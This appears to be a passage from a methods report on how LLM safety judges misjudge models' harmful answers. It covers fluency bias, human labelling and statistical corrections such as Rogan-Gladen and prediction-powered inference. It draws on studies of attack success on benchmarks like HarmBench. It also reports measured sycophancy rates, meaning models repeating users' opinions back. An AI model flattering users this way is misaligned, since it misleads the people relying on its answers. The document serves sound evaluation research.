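Eiras and colleagues turned fluent answers into other fluent answers. A test of fluency has to go between clumsy and fluent writing, in both directions:

1. Collect answers that aren't refusals from a weak model and a strong one.
2. Fix the grammar and word order of the weak model's answers and roughen the strong model's, without adding or removing content.
3. Show both versions to people who don't know the judge's verdicts, and drop any pair whose content has changed.
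4. Have the judge score both versions. Compare the share it flags as unsafe, separately for truly harmful and truly harmless answers.

In the earlier example, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 on the newer model and 0.60 on the older one. Suppose it flags 60 of the older model's 100 harmful answers as written, and 85 after an editor tidies them up. Wording then accounts for 25 points of the 30-point gap. Making the newer model's answers less fluent should lower the judge's sensitivity by a similar amount. If it doesn't, the editor may have changed more than the wording.

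Keeping the content fixed is hard when the original is badly garbled. An editor has to guess what "Tin bottom the layer take two two" means to turn it into a clear instruction. The clear version is more useful to someone stealing biscuits, so on the view of Souly and colleagues, a judge should score it higher. Evaluators who share that view can also have people rate the harm in both versions, subtract the change in the human ratings from the change in the judge's scores, and treat only the remainder as bias.

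The comparison with human ratings matters because people also react to surface features. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, while human ratings correlated at 0.44.

Some verdicts will also change by chance. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) therefore measures how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit and how often it does so when the text is unchanged. If a judge reverses 4% of its verdicts on identical text, a 5% reversal rate after rewording is weak evidence that fluency affects its verdicts.

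The rewriting can introduce its own bias, because a language model asked to change one feature often changes others. *RATE* (2024) showed this with reward models, which score answers during training. The researchers put typos into texts that began with a vowel, then had a language model rewrite them to begin with a consonant. The language model also fixed the typos. In one example, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made starting with a consonant appear to be worth 2 points. When the language model changed the text back to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6.

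The remedy in *RATE* is to compare the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, since both have been through the same process. For a clumsy answer, that means polishing it, making the polished version clumsy again, and comparing those two rewrites without using the original. *RATE* puts the cost of doing this for 25,000 film reviews at about $60, so the human check would be the expensive part of a fluency test.

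Evaluators need to repeat the test for each judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used controlled edits to measure 12 biases, including length and position bias. The overall susceptibility rate was 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Labelling answers from every model

Human labels can show that a judge is less accurate on one model even if nobody knows why. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) describes a sensible way to collect them. The first author labelled 520 answers as a pilot, used that experience to write a criterion for success, and fixed it before labelling the study's 1,040 answers. The labelling screen showed the request, the answer and the criterion, but no judge's verdict. The author could mark an answer as unsure and return to it later. For a comparison between models, the screen should also hide which model wrote the answer, and more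 than one person should label it.

The sample has to include answers that the judge passed as safe. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), two people labelled 200 answers and found ten harmful ones among those that a safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of the ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Where the first judge was unsure, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful answers. A stronger second judge can therefore help with doubtful cases but still miss nearly all the harmful answers that the first judge confidently passed. Evaluators who send only disputed answers to human reviewers won't find these errors.

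Sampling by verdict is efficient, but it distorts the error rates unless the evaluators weight the labels. Here is what the judge would do with 1,000 answers from the older model in the example:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 120 | 80 |
| Truly safe | 40 | 760 |

If people label 100 flagged answers and 100 passed ones, they will on average find 75 unsafe answers in the first group and 9.5 in the second. These raw counts give the judge a sensitivity of 75/84.5, or 0.89, but the true figure is 0.60. The raw counts overstate sensitivity because each flagged answer in the sample represents 1.6 answers, while each passed one represents 8.4. Multiplying the counts by these weights recovers the totals of 120 and 80 unsafe answers, which give the correct sensitivity of 120/200. *Jev-as-a-Reward* applies a correction of this kind to a group of answers in which 94.5%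 were refusals and 5.5% had substantive content.

### Differential item functioning

Educational testers have long had a similar problem. If one group of pupils does worse on a question, the question may be unfair or the group may know less about the subject. Testers distinguish these explanations by comparing pupils of equal ability. If such pupils have different chances of answering correctly depending on their group, the question shows differential item functioning.

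To apply this to a judge, evaluators can match answers by how harmful people rated them, and then ask whether the judge flags one model's answers more often than another's. The Mantel-Haenszel method does this in bands. In the invented results below, each model has 100 answers in each band:

| Human rating | Flagged, large model | Flagged, small model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 10 | 5 | 2.1 |
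| Borderline | 50 | 34 | 1.9 |
| Harmful | 90 | 82 | 2.0 |

In band $k$, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the large model's flagged and unflagged answers, $c_k$ and $d_k$ the small model's, and $n_k$ the total. The combined odds ratio is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k}$$

The odds ratio here is 1.98, so the odds that the judge flags an answer are about twice as high if the large model wrote it, even though people found the answers equally harmful. Testers usually multiply the logarithm of the ratio by −2.35, which gives −1.6 here. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives the common cut-offs, which treat an absolute value below 1 as negligible and 1.5 or more as large, so this effect is large. At the threshold for a large effect, the odds ratio is about 1.89, so an answer with a 50% chance of being flagged if one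 model wrote it would have a 35% chance if the other did.

The combined ratio can miss the bias completely if the bias changes direction between bands. The judge in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 on fluent answers, but 0.8 and 0.2 on clumsy ones. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the odds ratio is 2.25 in the harmful band and 0.44 in the harmless one, and the combined ratio is exactly 1. Evaluators should look at each band before combining them.

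Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied the method to HarmBench, using published results for 81 models on 398 prompts. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matched in three bands by overall tendency to refuse. To avoid mistaking chance for bias, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which no prompt favoured either developer, and flagged only prompts whose apparent bias exceeded what the simulations produced.

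Models from the two developers still differed on a handful of prompts. Most of the flags disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched models on the same kind of prompt, such as direct requests or copyright requests, instead of on the whole benchmark. A developer's models may be better at refusing one kind of request than another, which a single overall score hides.

Their matching score came from language-model judges, not people. If a judge scored everything one developer's models wrote too low by the same amount, those models' matching scores would fall too, and the comparison would hide the bias. This kind of audit can find prompts that are unusual for one group, but not a bias that affects every prompt, such as a general penalty for clumsy prose. To find that kind of bias, evaluators need to match on human labels.

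A related method estimates how strict each judge is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness, using a questionnaire that researchers had calibrated on human raters. Their model has the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{category } k)}{P(\text{category } k-1)} = \text{hatefulness} - \text{question difficulty} - \text{rater's threshold} - \text{step}_k$$

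Each judge gets its own threshold, so a strict judge and a lenient one can agree on which comments are worse. Evaluators could add a term for each pair of judge and target model. A term far from zero would mean that the judge was unusually strict or lenient with that model, given how harmful the model's answers were.

Across 33 models, Sachdeva and Boudol also found that more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds for hatefulness (r = 0.52). Upgrading a judge may therefore change its strictness as well as its accuracy. They found that high agreement between judges can hide a faulty scale. The judges agreed well on the question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.758), but the steps between its answer categories were out of order.

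### Correcting the score with the judge's error rates

Once evaluators know the judge's sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $p$ on a model, they can solve the measured-rate formula for the true rate. Epidemiologists do this with imperfect medical tests and call the result the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{m - p}{s - p}$$

For the newer and older models, which both have a true unsafe rate of 20%, it gives:

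| Model | Measured rate | Error rates used | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 22% | Its own | (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) | 20% |
| Older | 16% | Its own | (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) | 20% |
| Older | 16% | The newer model's | (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) | 13% |

The correction in the last row is worse than none, because it widens the measured gap between the models from 6 points, all of it due to the judge, to 7. When two models share one set of error rates, $p$ cancels and the corrected gap is $(m_1 - m_2)/(s - p)$. Since $s - p$ is below 1 for any imperfect judge, the correction magnifies the measured gap, including any part that the judge created.

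The formula also needs error rates calculated separately for unsafe and safe answers. For a model with a measured unsafe rate of 30%, the sensitivity and false-positive rate implied by Said and Sani's counts would give a corrected rate of 23%. Their published percentages are shares of all the answers checked. Anyone who used those in the formula would get 30% and might conclude that the score needed no correction.

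Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the uncertainty of the corrected rate. If the judge scores $n$ answers, and people have found $n_u$ unsafe and $n_s$ safe answers in a separate labelled sample, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + \dfrac{(1-\hat{\alpha})^2\,p(1-p)}{n_s} + \dfrac{\hat{\alpha}^2\,s(1-s)}{n_u}}{(s-p)^2}$$

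The first term is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Dividing by $(s-p)^2$ enlarges all three. If the judge scores 400 answers from the older model, the raw 16% has a 95% margin of about ±3.6 points. Dividing by 0.55 would widen that margin to ±6.5 even if the evaluators knew the error rates exactly. If they estimated the error rates from 200 answers labeled by humans, 40 of them as unsafe, the margin would be ±9.9.

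The same calculation for the newer model, with a divisor of 0.85, gives ±6.1 points. The margin on the difference between the two models would be about ±12 points, so the corrected scores might not reveal a real gap of 10 points. The uncorrected result was wrong, although it looked more impressive.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). GPT-4.1 mini judged six target models, ranging from the 3-billion-parameter FastChat-T5 to GPT-4. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to check the result. The correction reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95–99% of trials. The intervals were wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

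Lee and colleagues estimate that, for a single model and a very large test set, about 200 labels would bring the interval below 10 points in one typical case. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a similar number of labels to correct a classifier that decided whether pairs of points from different reviews of a paper were similar. The classifier was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge that this assumes the error rates are the same across all of those pairs.

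They also had to set an estimate to zero whenever the measured rate fell below the false-positive rate of 3.2%. This will often happen in safety testing, because many models rarely give harmful answers to plain requests. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers and measures an unsafe rate of 4%, the formula gives a negative number, and we can conclude only that the true rate is low.

### Prediction-powered inference

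Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels more directly. The evaluators take the judge's average over all answers, then add the average gap between the human label and the judge's label on a random sample:

$$\hat{\alpha} = m + \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}(h_i - j_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of answers that people labelled, $h_i$ is 1 if people called answer $i$ unsafe, and $j_i$ is 1 if the judge did.

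In a random sample of 200 answers from the older model, 40 would be unsafe. The judge would miss 16 of them and wrongly flag 8 of the 160 safe ones, so it would undercount unsafe answers by (16 − 8)/200, or 4 percentage points. Adding 4 points to the judge's rate of 16% gives a corrected rate of 20%. In a sample of the same size from the newer model, the judge would miss 4 unsafe answers and wrongly flag 8 safe ones, so it would overcount by 2 points. Subtracting 2 points from the judge's rate of 22% also gives 20%.

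A refined version, which statisticians call PPI++, chooses how much weight to give the judge. With a weight of zero, the estimate is simply the average of the human labels. If the judge is poor, the weight falls and the evaluators end up relying mostly on people. Applying the standard variance formulas to the two example models, with 200 human labels each and 400 further answers that only the judge has scored, gives these margins in percentage points:

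| Method | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (biased) | ±4.1 | ±3.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, own error rates | ±6.1 | ±9.9 |
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 | ±5.5 |
| Prediction-powered, judge at full weight | ±5.3 | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±4.1 | ±4.8 |

Evaluators would have done better to ignore the judge and average the 200 human labels than to use the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges was accurate enough for their correction to beat the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another test of conversational answers, GPT-4.1 mini was already accurate enough.

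Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because it works when the share of unsafe answers differs between the labelled sample and the full set. Suppose people label only attacked prompts, on which half of the older model's answers are unsafe. If the judge's error rates are the same on those prompts as on the full set, Rogan-Gladen still gives 20%. The average human-minus-judge gap would be +17.5 points, so prediction-powered inference would give 33.5%. Evaluators can avoid this error by sampling at random from the answers they are scoring, or by weighting the sample to match them.

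The advantage of Rogan-Gladen depends on error rates that stay the same, which is exactly what a comparison between fluent and clumsy models calls into question. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they don't. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-subject exam questions with known answers, so he could check every estimate. On biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

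| Estimate | Gemma's lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge put the wrong model ahead, and correcting both models with the same error rates more than doubled the mistake. The value of $s - p$ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing −12.7 by Qwen's 0.38 gives almost the same value as the −33 in the table. Using each model's own rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right, but it overstated the lead and its interval missed the true value.

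In this case the judge was less accurate on the larger and newer of the two models. So was a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, a later release from Gemma 3's family. The questions tested knowledge, not safety, but the result suggests that judges are not always less accurate on small or old models.

On mathematics, the judges' accuracy differed much less between the two models, and the differences could have been due to chance. The true gap was 0.3 points, but using the same error rates for both models still produced a false gap of 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats similar accuracy on both models as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates. Prediction-powered inference gave gaps of about 1 point or less. Fiedler notes that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) had found it more efficient than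 Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no labels.

Evaluators comparing models by size or generation need separate human labels for each model, whichever method they choose. Once they have those labels, prediction-powered inference generally makes better use of them.

### Adjusting for fluency by regression

Evaluators can also try to estimate what the judge would have said if both models had written equally well. The best-known example is about length. AlpacaEval has a judge choose between a model's answer and a baseline answer, and developers could raise their scores by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. For each model, the evaluators fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form:

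$$\log\frac{P(\text{judge prefers the model})}{1 - P(\text{judge prefers the model})} = \text{model} + \text{instruction} + b \times \text{length difference}$$

They then set the length difference to zero and average the predicted choices. This raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

A fluency version of the regression would replace length with a fluency rating and predict whether the judge flags an answer as unsafe. Refusals would complicate this because a small model's most fluent answers may well be its stock refusals, so the regression could associate fluency with safety even if fluency had no effect on the judge's decisions. The models' fluency also has to overlap. If one model always writes well and the other never does, no regression can separate the effect of fluency from the effect of the model.

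The deeper objection is that fluency is sometimes part of the harm. Imagine a benchmark that forbids writing letters that falsely blame a flatmate's dog for the missing biscuits. Suppose 80% of fluent letters would fool the flatmate, compared with 20% of clumsy ones, and that the judge recognises which letters would work without a single mistake. A large model writes 90% of its letters fluently, and a small one writes 10% fluently:

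| | Large model | Small model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters that would fool the flatmate | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| After setting fluency to the same level | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The judge was perfect, so there was no bias to remove, and the adjustment wiped out a real difference in what the two models can do to the flatmate. On the willingness-and-ability view, the adjusted score is therefore wrong. For someone comparing safeguards, the zero is right, because both models agreed to write every letter.

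Adding the human harm label to the regression avoids this. The coefficient on fluency then shows whether the judge scores a clumsy answer differently from a fluent one that people consider equally harmful. In the letters example it would be zero, because the judge's scores match the human labels. Evaluators could then remove only the part of the score that comes from the judge's mistakes. But they would need human labels for each model, and with those they could use prediction-powered inference without measuring fluency.

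### Multiple choice

Answer keys avoid the problem of judging prose, but switching to multiple choice changes what the benchmark measures. Gringras followed up his larger experiment with a study of 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended form, which five models answered under two set-ups. The largest difference was on sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the user's opinion back. These are the shares of answers that were not sycophantic:

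| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points in multiple choice but trailed it by 15 in the open-ended format. DeepSeek and Mistral also switched order. On BBQ, a stereotype test, the models differed by up to 6.7 points in multiple choice and by at most 2.5 in the open-ended format.

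The change in format also changed the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended ones. The gaps could come from the models' behaviour, the judge's errors or both. Human labels on the open-ended answers would help to separate these causes. Gringras suggests that a multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering option, which an open-ended question doesn't. Length doesn't seem to explain the sycophancy scores, since sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers were almost the same length on average.

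The same format doesn't always give higher scores. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, every model did better in multiple choice, by 9.2 points overall. All five models are large, so the study can't show whether small models gain or lose more from the change in format.

Multiple choice works best as a second measurement, because choosing "I would refuse" from a list is weak evidence that a model would refuse when someone asks it for help. If two models rank in the same order on multiple choice and written answers, poor prose is unlikely to explain the order. If the order differs, the evaluators must decide which format is closer to the behaviour they care about.

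### A procedure for comparing two models

1. *Save every answer*, along with the prompt, the exact model version and the length limit. Gringras found two scoring faults by reading answers beside their scores. One of them, an error in a text-matching rule, had created a false gap of 48 points.
2. *Freeze the judge.* Fix its version, its instructions and the cut-off between safe and unsafe before looking at any results.
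3. *Score the old and new models' answers together*, in mixed order and without the models' names. A published score for the old model isn't a substitute, because an earlier judge may have produced it.
4. *Have people label a random sample from each model*, without seeing the verdicts or the models' names. If the sample favours flagged answers, weight the labels.
5. *Correct each model's score with its own labels.* Publish the raw and corrected rates, the number of labels, and the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate on each model, all with intervals. If the judge is poor on either model or much better on one, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim, and not shopping for the method that gives the most favourable result.
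6. *Report refusals, harm, quality and unclear answers separately.*

For two invented models, the main results might look like this:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 60% | 60% |
| Unclear answers | 14% | 2% |
| Unsafe rate, corrected | 20% | 20% |
| Average quality of unsafe answers, from 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The two models refuse equally often and give clearly unsafe answers equally often, so anyone comparing their safeguards would also want to know what the older model's unclear answers contain. Someone worried about misuse today could multiply the unsafe rate by the quality, which gives 0.08 for the older model and 0.18 for the newer one.
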